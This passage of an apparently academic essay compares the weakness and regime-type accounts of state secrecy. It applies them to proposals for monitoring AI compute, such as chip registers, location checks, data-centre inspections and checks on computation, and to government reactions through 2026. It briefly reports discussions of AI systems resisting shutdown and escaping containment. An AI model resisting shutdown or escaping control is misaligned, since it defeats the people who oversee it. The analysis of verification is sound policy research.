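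A state's willingness to report may also depend on who asks. Risse found, according to a summary by Peace Research Center Prague, that democracies were more willing to support nuclear arms control when other democracies proposed it. Reports to the UN cannot show such a preference because they are addressed to all members.

### What a form can hide

Counting reports gives equal weight to very different documents. Eight of the 62 governments on the 2025 list sent nil reports, including Andorra and Liechtenstein, which have no army. Kuwait is also listed as submitting a nil report, although it has an army, navy and air force. The UN publishes the reports it receives without auditing them. The Register has the same problem with small states, since UNODA's *Note verbale UNROCA Reporting Cycle 2026* (2026) invites countries with nothing to declare to send nil reports.

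Even the longest spending form can contain little detail. Australia used it in 2025 but put all A$14 billion of its equipment purchases under "other", leaving the lines for aircraft, missiles and ships blank. Argentina filled in several of those lines, but a researcher who counted forms would give both governments the same score.

A government can also publish military budget information at home without reporting to the UN. SIPRI found that 45 of 47 sub-Saharan African states published at least one official military budget document online between 2012 and 2017, while worldwide reporting to the UN declined, according to Inter Press Service. Kazakhstan did roughly the reverse, as SIPRI found no breakdown in its national budget for 2021, but the country sent the UN the longest reporting form in 2025.

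Reports of military spending reveal little about the forces themselves. China announces a defence budget every year but does not say how many warheads it has. A state that wants to look open while protecting its missiles can report its spending at little risk, so a high reporting rate among weak states would not refute the view that military weakness makes states resist transparency.

### A better test

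A fair test would look at what a state discloses to a particular rival. For each pair of rivals in each year, a researcher could score disclosure (D) from 0 for nothing to 4 for on-site inspection, with totals, detailed breakdowns and data exchanges in between. The basic regression would be

D = a + b₁A + b₂W + b₃(A × W) + controls.

A is 1 if the disclosing state is authoritarian and 0 if it is democratic. W is 1 if the state is weaker than the rival and 0 otherwise. The regression estimates how much each factor changes disclosure while holding the others constant. The controls would include income, region, alliances and whether the rival discloses the same information in return.

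If the weakness account is right, b₂ should be clearly negative and b₁ close to zero. The regime account predicts the opposite. The interaction, b₃, shows whether weakness has a different effect in an authoritarian state. For a simple illustration, replace the five-point score with the share of states that admit inspectors:

| | Democratic | Authoritarian |
|---|---|---|
| **As strong as the rival, or stronger** | 80% | 40% |
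| **Weaker than the rival** | 50% | 10% or 30% |

Here weakness lowers the rate of admitting inspectors by 30 points among democracies, and authoritarian rule lowers it by 40 among strong states. If the two effects add up, 10% of weak autocracies will admit inspectors and b₃ is zero. If 30% do, b₃ is plus 20 points, meaning that either factor alone is enough to cause many refusals and adding the other has a smaller effect. A negative b₃ would mean that each factor increases the other's effect. Coe and Vaynman's argument gives a reason to expect a negative b₃, since inspectors learn more in a closed state and what they learn is more dangerous to a weak one.

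Hollyer and colleagues, Risse, and the study of military spending each cover part of this design, but none measures disclosure to a named rival. It is unclear whether anyone has run the full regression.

A researcher comparing military reporting across countries would have to assemble the data from scattered agreements. India and Pakistan have exchanged lists of their nuclear installations every January since 1992, which the UN schemes don't cover. In 2011, NATO governments stopped sending Russia, and only Russia, their figures on conventional forces. The researcher would also have to record when a rival asked for information, because a state can't refuse a request it never received.

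Measuring relative strength is a deeper problem, because estimates of a state's forces are least reliable when the state is secretive. If outsiders tend to overestimate hidden forces, as the Americans did with Soviet bombers, some weak states will appear strong in the data, and the regression will understate the effect of weakness. Later estimates from archives would help with older cases, but not with China today.

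There may also be too few informative cases. If about half of 20 weak democracies and half of 20 strong autocracies disclosed, the margin of error on the difference between their disclosure rates would be about plus or minus 31 percentage points. Observing the same 40 states for 30 years would reduce that margin less than 1,200 independent cases would, because most governments rarely change their policy.

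## What compute monitoring would reveal

Few weak democracies or strong autocracies have had to answer a rival's request for inspections. Under proposals to monitor the computing power used for AI, many governments would face such a request at once, including that of Britain, a democracy with few AI chips. Some of the measures would reveal little more than the size of a building, while others would let outsiders examine the AI system inside it. A government might accept the first kind and refuse the second, so its answer to each measure matters more than its answer to the whole package.

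### Why monitor the chips

Developers train the most capable AI systems on thousands of specialised chips that run together for months. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) limits its proposals to computing on this scale, which would exempt smaller users.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives three reasons why governments could control computing power more easily than data, algorithms or finished models. Large training runs need buildings and a lot of electricity, so outsiders can detect them. Governments can keep buyers from getting the chips. And the number of arithmetic operations in a training run is a rough guide to what the resulting system can do.

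The chips also come from very few suppliers. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements. It notes that Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, that only three firms make the fast memory these chips need, and that only the Dutch firm ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Monitors at a handful of factories could therefore count most new chips before anyone used them.

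### Watching from outside

In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) of the research group Epoch AI used satellite photographs to study one of China's largest AI sites, in Inner Mongolia. They measured the rooftop cooling units, worked out how much heat these could remove, and concluded that the computers in four buildings could draw up to 286 megawatts. Water vapour and moving fans suggested that some buildings were in use. Other buildings looked nearly identical but had few cooling towers, so they probably did not hold powerful AI chips.

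Cottier and Bye then used estimates of Huawei's chip sales to put the site's working capacity at 81,000 "H100-equivalents", a unit based on one of Nvidia's chips, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. Satellite monitoring can thus establish that a large site exists and roughly how powerful it is, but not what its chips are computing. Electricity records would narrow the capacity range, but Ansari points out that power use alone does not distinguish AI training from, say, a climate simulation.

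Unlike satellite monitoring, collecting electricity records for each site requires the government's consent. These records would show a rival which sites matter most, and so which to attack or sabotage in a war. An agreement could limit this exposure by having an international body hold the records and report only the sites that exceed an agreed size.

Much of this information is already public. Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, reports that Epoch AI has catalogued more than 60 very large sites that are operating or under construction. Together they have capacity equal to about 27% of the world's installed AI computing power, and three of them are in China.

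AMC Insights (2026), from Uppsala University, proposes combining electricity data with chip export records and patterns of cloud use. Anomalies would trigger inspections automatically, so no government would have to accuse another. In the test ban talks, China objected to inspections prompted by a rival's spies, and automatic triggers would partly meet that objection. But American companies and their suppliers would hold much of the data on chips and cloud use, so China might still object to the sources of the data.

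### Registers and location checks

A chip register would list the owner and location of every advanced chip. Seven of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include such a register. Checking it against factory records would show whether any chips were missing. The register would have to record each chip's type as well as the number of chips, because China has about 18% of the world's AI chips but only about 10% of the computing power, according to Epoch AI figures reported by 何 (2026) in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*.

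A full register would reveal a country's total computing capacity, which companies supply its armed forces, and how it obtained each chip. Outsiders already know part of this. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips to the companies that owned them. To protect the rest, an international body could keep the entries secret and tell members only whether the totals matched.

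Location checks would test whether a chip is where its owner says it is. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, from the American think tank IAPS, discusses visits, remote video tours and a method based on signal delay, in which a computer at a known place sends the chip a message and times the reply. Signals travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, so if the round trip takes ten milliseconds, the chip must be within 1,000 kilometres of the computer.

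A single location measurement can show that a chip has not been moved to a distant country without revealing which building it is in. Measurements from several places would narrow down the location, so a state worried about attacks could insist on limiting how many are taken. But even a rough location would be sensitive if the chip was not supposed to be in the country.

### Inside the data centre

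The *Summary* (2026) by MIRI, an American research institute, suggests that international inspectors could count chips and examine them for tampering, much as inspectors counted weapons under START. They would need to examine only a sample. Cottier and Bye's estimate implies that the Horinger site has about 113,000 chips in operation. If 1% of them did not match the register, inspectors who checked 300 at random would have a 95% chance of finding at least one discrepancy.

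Inspectors might also see how the operator connects its chips, which customers rent them, how guards protect the building, and whether the armed forces use part of the site. Managed access, as in chemical weapons inspections, could reduce this exposure. Inspectors could choose which racks to check while the operator hid customers' names and unrelated machines.

Monitors could also stay mostly outside data centres. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes watching their gates for chips going in or out, as Americans once watched the gates of the Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk. It suggests focusing security cameras inside on the chips. These measures would confirm that the number of chips had not changed, but would not show what they were doing.

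A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would require continuous checks at declared sites, including measurements of power, heat and network traffic. If these checks could not provide enough assurance, the owner would have to switch the chips off. A government that relied on a site for military work would therefore risk losing the use of its chips as well as exposing the work.

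### Checking what a computation was

The most intrusive measures would establish what the chips had computed. Baker and colleagues describe three technical approaches:

- Security features in the chips log what they do.
- Devices on the cables intercept the data that chips exchange.
- Sensors record power use, and inspectors rerun part of the declared work to see whether it gives the same result and accounts for the power.

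Governments could supplement compute monitoring with whistleblower programmes, interviews and their own intelligence. Together, these could show whether a training run stayed within a limit or whether a developer had tested the right model before releasing it.

These checks also need access to the most valuable secrets. A rival that obtained the model, its code or its training data could copy years of work, and might find weaknesses to exploit in a military system. Researchers at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative illustrate the problem by contrasting monitoring road traffic, which is not very sensitive, with checking the formula for Coca-Cola, which is. An ideal scheme would show that a state was following the rules without exposing either side's most important secrets.

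One way to limit what monitoring reveals is to analyse the records on a small group of computers that both sides have secured, and to release only a yes or no. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) covers the earlier step of collecting those records. It proposes a device on the link between a data centre's chips and the outside world that would capture traffic as evidence for later checks. Rivals would find it hard to agree on a processor they both trust, and the design does not need one.

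Most of this equipment does not exist yet. Ansari finds that the tools most useful for a treaty are the least mature, and cites an estimate that developing them would take 18 months to four years, and that it would take four more years for enough chips to include them. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) concludes more optimistically that governments could verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. Until then, a government that refuses such checks may doubt that they would protect its secrets.

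### Military and civilian uses

In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) argue that how hard a technology is to control depends on how easily outsiders can tell its military uses from its civilian ones and how widely armed forces and businesses use it. If the uses look alike, inspectors need closer access. If the technology is widely used, closer access exposes more unrelated secrets. Technologies with both problems fall into a "dead zone", where monitoring good enough to catch cheating reveals too much.

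In a test of this claim on 24 weapons technologies, five were in the dead zone for at least part of their history: cyber weapons, drones, motor vehicles, biotechnology and space technology. Only biotechnology became subject to an arms control agreement while in the dead zone, and that agreement, the Biological Weapons Convention, had serious verification problems.

Space weapons show how a technology can enter the dead zone. By the 1970s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it. Armed forces and businesses were also finding many more uses for satellites. In talks on banning anti-satellite weapons, the Soviet Union wanted the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle, which Washington considered civilian. The Reagan administration told Congress in 1984 that nobody could verify a comprehensive ban, and that the inspections needed could create "an unacceptable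 risk" to American secrets.

Civilian nuclear plants also look much like parts of a weapons programme, but nuclear technology has few other uses, so an inspector at a reactor learns little about a country's army or the rest of its industry. Vaynman and Volpe think this is why so many states accepted intrusive nuclear inspections.

They expect AI to fall into the dead zone because military and civilian systems may differ only in code that outsiders cannot see, and because AI is spreading through armies and economies alike. They suggest that governments try to limit what states do with AI rather than what they possess, although a violation would then come to light only after it had done damage.

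This prediction may be too pessimistic for limits on computing power. Vaynman and Volpe left components such as microprocessors out of their study, so it does not directly test agreements on chips. If an agreement limited the size of every training run, inspectors would have to tell large runs from small ones, but not military runs from civilian ones. The second problem would remain, because one data centre may serve a bank, a chatbot and the army.

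Large data centres therefore look more like the aircraft and warships in Vaynman and Volpe's study, which are easy to recognise but have many uses. States reached agreements on these weapons, usually by relying on their own intelligence or restricting where inspectors could go. By this reasoning, states are more likely to accept satellite monitoring, registers and monitors at the gates than checks on the computation itself.

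### Who is weak

People in nearly 150 countries use AI, but two countries control most of the infrastructure, according to GZERO Media's *AI is global, but its powerhouses aren’t* (2026). Russia, Britain and the Gulf monarchies are therefore weak in computing power, and the United States is far ahead of China.

| Measure | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Share of AI computing power acquired since 2022 | 72% | About 10% |
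| Electrical capacity of all data centres | 56 GW | Over 24 GW |
| Leading site | Colossus 2, Tennessee | Horinger, with about 7% of Colossus 2's computing power |
| Main chip designer | Nvidia | Huawei, with about a twenty-fifth of Nvidia's output of computing power |

The first row gives the Epoch AI figures that 何 reports. The second comes from *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026), and the last from *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026). China's gap is much smaller in electricity than in computing power, so electricity data alone would make China look stronger than it is. The Horinger comparison, which Epoch AI published in November 2026, compares single sites and exaggerates the national gap. Cottier and Bye think two other Chinese sites may match or slightly exceed Horinger.

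Export controls are a major reason for the gap, which is unlikely to close soon. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable high-speed memory as China's domestic supply in 2028, its output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's.

In the weakness account, the threshold for nuclear weapons is a survivable force, but computing power has no obvious equivalent. If the advantage comes from training better systems than a rival, a state's safety depends on how far behind it is, and no fixed number of chips is enough. The account therefore gives China a reason to resist monitoring until it has nearly caught up. Vaynman and Volpe note that China already seems unwilling to consider arms control before it reaches parity with the United States.

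### Hiding chips from the supplier

China has a reason to hide its chips that does not apply to its warheads. The United States restricts sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and a register of China's chips would show where those restrictions were failing. Learning how many warheads China has would not let the United States cut off the supply, because China makes them itself.

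ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an estimate by a newsletter on Chinese technology, finds that Chinese users have access to about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. It divides the total by source:

| Source | H100-equivalents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Rented from data centres abroad | 1,026,000 | 36% |
| Made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 32% |
| Bought legally from foreign companies | 460,000 | 16% |
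| Smuggled | 452,000 | 16% |

Smuggled and rented chips make up about half the total and are the least certain parts of the estimate. If inspectors recorded the serial number of a smuggled chip, American officials could trace its first buyer and perhaps close the smuggling route. Renting chips abroad is mostly legal, but Congress might decide to restrict it if it had a reliable figure for how many are rented.

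Exposing a shortage could hurt China too. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* argues that selling China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could produce domestically until 2028 or 2029. Proof that China badly needed the chips would strengthen the case for withholding them. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) argues that democracies have only a short time to pull ahead in AI infrastructure. A Chinese official could reasonably expect supporters of that goal to use any data China disclosed.

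China publishes some information about its computing power. A reader of the ChinaTalk article pointed to a speech on the website of China's National Data Administration that put the country's AI computing power at the end of 2025 at 1.59 million petaflops (a petaflop is a thousand trillion operations per second). A large national figure may encourage investors and suggest that export controls have failed, without revealing where the chips came from.

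American openness is also limited. ChinaTalk asked the four major American cloud companies how much of their computing power served Chinese firms, and none would say. Even the US government may not know, because it has no general rule requiring these companies to identify their customers.

Negotiators could test how much export controls matter by promising not to punish anyone over chips already in China. Baker and colleagues suggest that reliable checks on how buyers use chips could also replace some blanket export bans. If China still refused a confidential register after such an offer, fear of losing its chip supply would be a less convincing explanation for the refusal. But China would have to believe that the offer would last, and Iraq gave up on inspections partly because it concluded that compliance would not end sanctions.

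### What each account predicts

If military weakness explains resistance, states would most resist measures that reveal shortages, hidden suppliers or targets. Under Coe and Vaynman's version of the regime account, a closed government would most resist measures that let outsiders see its other secrets. Visits and checks on computation would be especially sensitive if the police or censors used the same data centres.

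For China, the two accounts therefore differ mainly over the register, location checks and checks on computation. Russia, which is also subject to American export controls, should respond similarly. Britain buys its chips openly from allies, but a weaker democracy might still hesitate to show rivals how few it has. A Gulf monarchy that buys American chips under licence has little to hide from its supplier, though it may not want Iran to know which sites matter most.

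Neither account predicts strong American resistance. If the United States refused checks on computation because it wanted to protect its companies' models, that would count against both. The United States would then look more like the strong states in Green and Long's examples, which hid the methods that gave them an advantage.

The predictions in the table are not based on how governments have actually responded. They assume that an international body would share its findings with all members, that computation checks would release only a yes or no, and that export controls would stay in place. In each cell, the first word is the resistance expected under the weakness account, and the second is the resistance expected under the regime account. In the first row, governments can refuse to provide energy data but cannot refuse satellite observation.

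| Measure | China | United States | Russia | Britain | Gulf monarchy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites and energy data | Some / some | Little / little | Some / some | Some / little | Some / some |
| Chip register | Strong / some | Little / little | Strong / some | Some / little | Little / some |
| Location checks by signal delay | Strong / little | Little / little | Strong / little | Little / little | Little / little |
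| Data-centre inspection | Strong / strong | Little / little | Strong / strong | Some / little | Some / strong |
| Checks on computation | Some / strong | Little / little | Some / strong | Little / little | Little / strong |

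## How governments have responded to compute monitoring so far

By early December 2026, no government appears to have publicly asked a rival to register its AI chips or open its data centres to inspectors. No government has had to accept or refuse such a request, so the predictions about each measure remain mostly untested. Governments have made speeches about AI governance, argued over tracking features in American chips and started talks on AI safety. These give some idea of what each government would object to, but a government can support AI governance for years without letting anyone check its computers.

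### Xi's "technological monitoring"

On 17 July 2026, at the opening of the annual World AI Conference in Shanghai, Xi Jinping warned that governments must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control", according to MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). He also called for laws, regulations and "technological monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems" to prevent misuse and keep AI under human control.

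The phrase "technological monitoring" in Xi's Shanghai speech is more likely to be domestic policy language than an offer to accept inspection by other governments. He listed it among tools that a government normally uses on its own companies, and he had given the Politburo almost the same list in April 2025, when he was discussing how China should regulate AI at home. The Shanghai passage does not specify who would do the monitoring or whether foreigners would see the results.

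In the same speech, Xi called for shared governance rules and technical standards, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Shared standards could make verification easier later, because inspectors would need agreed definitions. But a country can adopt a standard without letting anyone check its compliance.

Earlier Chinese statements were just as general. In October 2023 the foreign ministry supported discussions at the UN about an international institution to govern AI. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang wanted a global framework "as soon as possible", and an action plan published the same day called for a widely recognised framework for safety. MIRI collected these statements to show that China is willing to cooperate, so it had good reason to include any promise to declare chips or admit inspectors, but none of the statements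 it quotes contains one.

### A new organisation in Shanghai

China proposed a world AI cooperation organisation in July 2025. A year later, 29 countries signed its founding agreement, according to *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, a set of observations from the Shanghai conference by Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026). The organisation's agenda is mostly training and access to data and computing power for developing countries, so a member reveals nothing about its own chips by joining.

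Graylin left the conference doubting that China would support proposals based on the danger of losing control of AI. Chinese regulators were mainly concerned with keeping politically sensitive material out of AI systems, and the leading companies treated safety as a matter of following government rules. Graylin thought China was more likely to support proposals to stop criminals or terrorists from using AI for cyber, biological or chemical attacks.

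This seems to conflict with Xi's warning about loss of control. MIRI notes that in September 2026 the committee that sets China's cybersecurity standards also discussed reports of AI systems resisting shutdown and escaping containment. Chinese leaders and standards officials may take the danger more seriously than the companies and regulators Graylin met. If so, senior officials might be more receptive to the proposals than the people who would have to carry them out.

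The reason for an agreement affects how much monitoring a government will tolerate. Limits on large training runs are mainly meant to stop anyone from building an AI system that nobody can control. A Chinese official who thinks that danger is remote will see little benefit in letting inspectors check what China's chips compute, even if the inspectors would learn nothing of military value. China might then refuse for a reason that has little to do with military weakness or regime type.

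Several people at the conference told Graylin, without being asked, that they would support an international standard for safety evaluation like those of the International Atomic Energy Agency. This was the most concrete opening for multilateral cooperation that Graylin found. But in China the agency inspects only the civilian nuclear sites that the government lists, so a Chinese official could support a similar body for AI while expecting to leave out every data centre the army uses.

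### What Chinese experts say about verification

Chinese specialists who write for foreign readers are open about the difficulties. *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) is a collection of essays by researchers connected with Tsinghua University's security centre in Beijing. Sun writes that nuclear weapons are too sensitive for much mutual transparency about AI's role in them in the near term, and that verification problems and a lack of trust make talks even harder. Sun recommends building on principles that both governments already accept before attempting technical cooperation on military matters.

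Xiao is more hopeful about civilian AI and suggests joint discussions on how to evaluate and test AI systems. Neither essay proposes counting chips. The essays are better evidence of what Chinese experts consider realistic than of what the government would accept.

A dispute over military AI shows some of the same worries. In February 2026, 85 countries attended a summit in Spain on its responsible use, but only 35 signed the closing declaration. China and the United States declined to sign it, according to Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*. Li Chijiang, who led the Chinese delegation, said that China would "maintain policy transparency". This pledge resembles China's old preference for disclosing its nuclear intentions rather than its forces.

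Jin Liang, a reporter for the state-run Beijing Daily, said that China was catching up in military AI and needed room to develop it, which fits the weakness account. Jin also thought that Washington wanted to protect its lead and avoid transparency. In Jin's view, both governments faced the same obstacle: military AI involves secrets that make any rule very hard to verify, and each feared that the other would cheat. Jin was not speaking for the government and had an obvious reason to criticise American motives. Still, a closed state and a democracy made the same decision, even if for different reasons.

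### The summons of Nvidia

China has reacted most sharply to tracking that would be built into American chips. In May 2025 members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require makers of advanced chips to provide a way to check where exported chips are. On 31 July China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, said it had summoned Nvidia over alleged "backdoors" in the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market to comply with American export controls.

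The regulator cited the lawmakers' demands for tracking and claims by American experts that Nvidia could already locate its chips and shut them down remotely. It told the company to explain the risks and supply evidence. Nvidia replied that its chips had no backdoors that would let anyone control them remotely.

The weakness account predicts strong Chinese resistance to location checks, because they could expose smuggled chips, while the regime account predicts little. The summons therefore favours the weakness account. But an agreed location check is quite different from a secret backdoor that allows remote shutdown. Any government, however many chips it had, would want to prevent a rival from disabling its data centres in a crisis.

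The United States has taken similar precautions against Chinese products, which shows that a strong democracy can also refuse to be watched through a rival's technology. Rules that took effect in March 2026 ban Chinese and Russian software from internet-connected cars on American roads, according to CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed*. American officials worry that the Chinese government could obtain location data and camera footage from such cars.

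This comparison makes the summons weaker evidence. Suppose China had an 80% chance of objecting if the weakness account is right and a 50% chance if the regime account is right. After learning of the summons, someone who initially thought the two accounts equally likely would put the weakness account at about 62%. But if almost any government would object to a rival's tracking device, the 50% figure should be higher. Raising it to 70% lowers the probability of the weakness account to about 53%.

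Beijing may also have wanted to steer Chinese companies towards domestic chips. Washington had cleared the way for H20 sales to resume only about two weeks before the summons. In December 2025 President Trump said he would also allow sales of the more powerful H200. By the following May the US government had reportedly licensed some Chinese buyers, but no chips had arrived. CSIS attributes the lack of deliveries to Communist Party restrictions on purchases. In November 2026 the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, still spoke of a "paucity of orders" from China, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

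If China buys fewer American chips, tracking by the manufacturer will cover less of the country's computing power. Monitoring Huawei's chips would require the Chinese government's consent, and the government could not blame an American company for the tracking.

### American checks on chips abroad

Congress was still working on the Chip Security Act in November 2026, one of three chip security bills it might add to the annual defence bill. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, a blog post by Rehman (2026), quotes the version a House committee passed in March. That version would require security mechanisms, within a year of becoming law, on advanced chips that are exported or transferred within a foreign country. The Commerce Department could choose among several kinds, such as location checks by signal or periodic audits at the buyer's site.

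Rehman objects that owners who know when an audit is coming could move smuggled chips beforehand. The objection is reasonable, because the bill does not require surprise visits, though it does not rule them out.

The American chip industry has also resisted. In March 2026 its trade association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip-Tracking Mandates Are Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026) says that Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who supports the bill, told the magazine that Nvidia staff had privately said they could meet the requirements. Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to the magazine. If Foster is right, the industry opposed the requirements more for business reasons than for technical ones. The Chinese summons had already shown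 Nvidia that a reputation for tracking could hurt its sales.

Nvidia has since moved somewhat closer to the lawmakers' position. On 1 December, IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026) reported that the company would require some foreign cloud providers to use Fleet Intelligence, a tool that verifies which chips they have and where. The Commerce Department could then use the results in its audits. Nvidia announced this just before its chief executive, Jensen Huang, was due to testify to the Senate about export controls.

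This could affect China more than its small purchases of chips suggest. According to Graylin and colleagues, Chinese companies still train their most advanced AI systems largely on Nvidia's recent Blackwell chips, which they access through partners abroad. But a location check would not identify who is renting those chips. The Commerce Department acted more directly on 16 November by tightening restrictions on Chinese use of chips in foreign data centres.

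These American measures are meant to catch smuggling to China, so they do not apply to chips inside the United States. They give Washington more information about computing abroad without giving Beijing any about computing in America. Chinese resentment of this one-sided arrangement is therefore weak evidence about how China would respond to a register that covered both countries.

### Washington and international control

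The US government has been more hostile than China's to international rules on AI, although both accounts imply that the United States would be open, since it is a democracy with far more computing power than any rival. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected centralised control of AI by international bodies. A day earlier, Trump had proposed to the General Assembly an AI system to help verify the ban on biological weapons, but that system would not let anyone check on American AI.

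Trump has kept to this position. At a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen in November 2026, he promised to block "globalist regulation" of AI, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi speak at APEC summit ahead of rare joint meeting* (2026). He said the technology had some bad elements but that he did not want to destroy its potential. After meeting Xi in September, he had been reluctant to add safeguards because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

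The United States could oppose international regulation of AI and still agree to admit inspectors or publish a count of its chips. But there is no public sign that it has offered foreign inspectors access to an American data centre, or that another government has asked for such access.

American secrecy has so far concerned AI systems more than chips. In April 2026 the American company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, an AI system that had found previously unknown security flaws in software. According to *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026), the company gave selected organisations access so they could protect themselves, but its chief executive refused a request from a Chinese think tank. In June the US government ordered Anthropic to restrict foreign access to Mythos and a related system, but later relaxed the order.

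Anthropic had a commercial secret to protect, and both the company and the government had reason to fear that attackers would exploit the system. These concerns, rather than weakness or a closed political system, explain the secrecy. The United States hid its tracking of Soviet submarines for a similar security reason. The same security concern would probably make the US government resist checks on what American chips compute, regardless of its view on a register.

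### The talks between Washington and Beijing

| Date | Meeting | What the governments announced on AI |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Officials in Geneva | No significant agreement |
| May 2026 | Trump and Xi in Beijing | A dialogue between the two governments, according to China |
| September 2026 | Trump and Xi in Washington | Talks to continue by November; a channel for reporting AI incidents |
| November 2026 | Trump and Xi in Shenzhen | Humans to be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to Bessent |

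Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, recalls that the United States sent technical experts to Geneva to discuss extreme risks, while China sent diplomats who wanted relief from export controls. The United States refused to exchange chips for safety promises.

The US-China dialogue on AI resumed slowly. On 19 May 2026, days after Trump's visit to Beijing, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said that the two leaders had agreed to hold talks on AI (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). The US government had not issued a similar statement when CSIS reviewed the summit soon after, though Bessent had mentioned a plan to share practices for keeping AI systems away from "nonstate actors". The US trade representative said that the two sides had not discussed chip export controls.

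During Xi's state visit in September, both governments confirmed the dialogue and agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which are nearly identical. The channel provides very limited transparency because each government decides what counts as an incident and what to tell the other. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that public statements did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

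Before the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said he expected the two sides to share their methods for testing advanced AI systems before release (ChinaTechNews, *US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). This is the publicly disclosed topic closest to verification. An American expert who explained a test for dangerous knowledge of biology would help Chinese developers test their own systems, but would not learn whether they had done so. Singer also wants to limit what experts share, and would withhold the prompts that get an AI system to reveal sensitive information.

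After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, points out that neither government has explained how this will work. The Chinese foreign ministry's account of the meeting, as EconoTimes summarises it, describes no specific safety mechanism. The agreement would also be very hard to verify, because an inspector who counted every chip in a military data centre still could not tell whether an officer would have to approve an attack.

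None of these published accounts mentions a chip register, inspections or access to data centres. The governments may have discussed them privately, as they reportedly did with visits to nuclear sites. But the kind of talks American experts want would make an agreement on chips difficult. MacCarthy and Schonander argue that the two sides should exchange technical advice rather than negotiate as they would over arms control, and should leave out export controls. The people Graylin met in Shanghai complained most about American export controls and blacklists of Chinese companies, and doubted that the United States would keep an agreement.

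A chip register would be hard to discuss under those rules. China would want to know whether Washington would use it to enforce export controls, and an American delegation that could not discuss those controls could not answer. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December in Miami, at the summit of the G20, a group of large economies.

### Russia, Europe, India and the Gulf

There is less evidence about other governments. Russia is among the reported founding members of the new organisation in Shanghai, along with other authoritarian states such as Belarus and democracies such as Brazil. Membership is weak evidence of how Russia would respond to monitoring, since the organisation does not ask for any.

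At the first international summit on AI safety, hosted by Britain in November 2023, Britain, China, France, India, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and the United States signed a declaration that international cooperation was the best way to address many of the risks. In February 2025, China, France and India signed the closing statement of a later summit in Paris, but Britain and the United States declined. Britain said the statement was not clear enough on global governance and did not deal properly with national security. None of these documents required governments to reveal how many chips they had, so we cannot tell from who signed them whether states resist transparency because of regime type or military weakness.

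The Gulf states provide better evidence because they have accepted conditions in return for chips. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department said it would let G42 of the United Arab Emirates and Humain of Saudi Arabia each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's advanced GB300 chips, provided the companies met strict security and reporting requirements.

Both companies have close ties to the ruling monarchies, so a simple regime account would predict more resistance. The weakness account fits better, because the Gulf states depend on the United States for protection as well as chips and have little reason to hide their purchases from it. But the offer was also very attractive, and reporting to a friendly supplier is much easier than admitting inspectors from a rival. The deal does not show whether either monarchy would let an international body check what its chips compute, which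 is where Coe and Vaynman's version of the regime account predicts the most trouble.

### Scoring the reactions

| Reaction | Weakness account | Regime account | Other likely motives |
|---|---|---|---|
| China calls for AI governance and "technological monitoring" | No clear evidence | No clear evidence | Influence over international rules |
| China summons Nvidia over tracking and backdoors | Some support | Little support | Fear of sabotage; promotion of Chinese chips; resentment of one-sided controls |
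| China stays out of the military AI declaration | Some support | Some support | Doubts about vague rules |
| United States stays out of the same declaration | Counts against | Counts against | Military freedom; keeping its lead |
| United States rejects international control of AI | Counts slightly against | Counts slightly against | Keeping its lead; dislike of international bodies |
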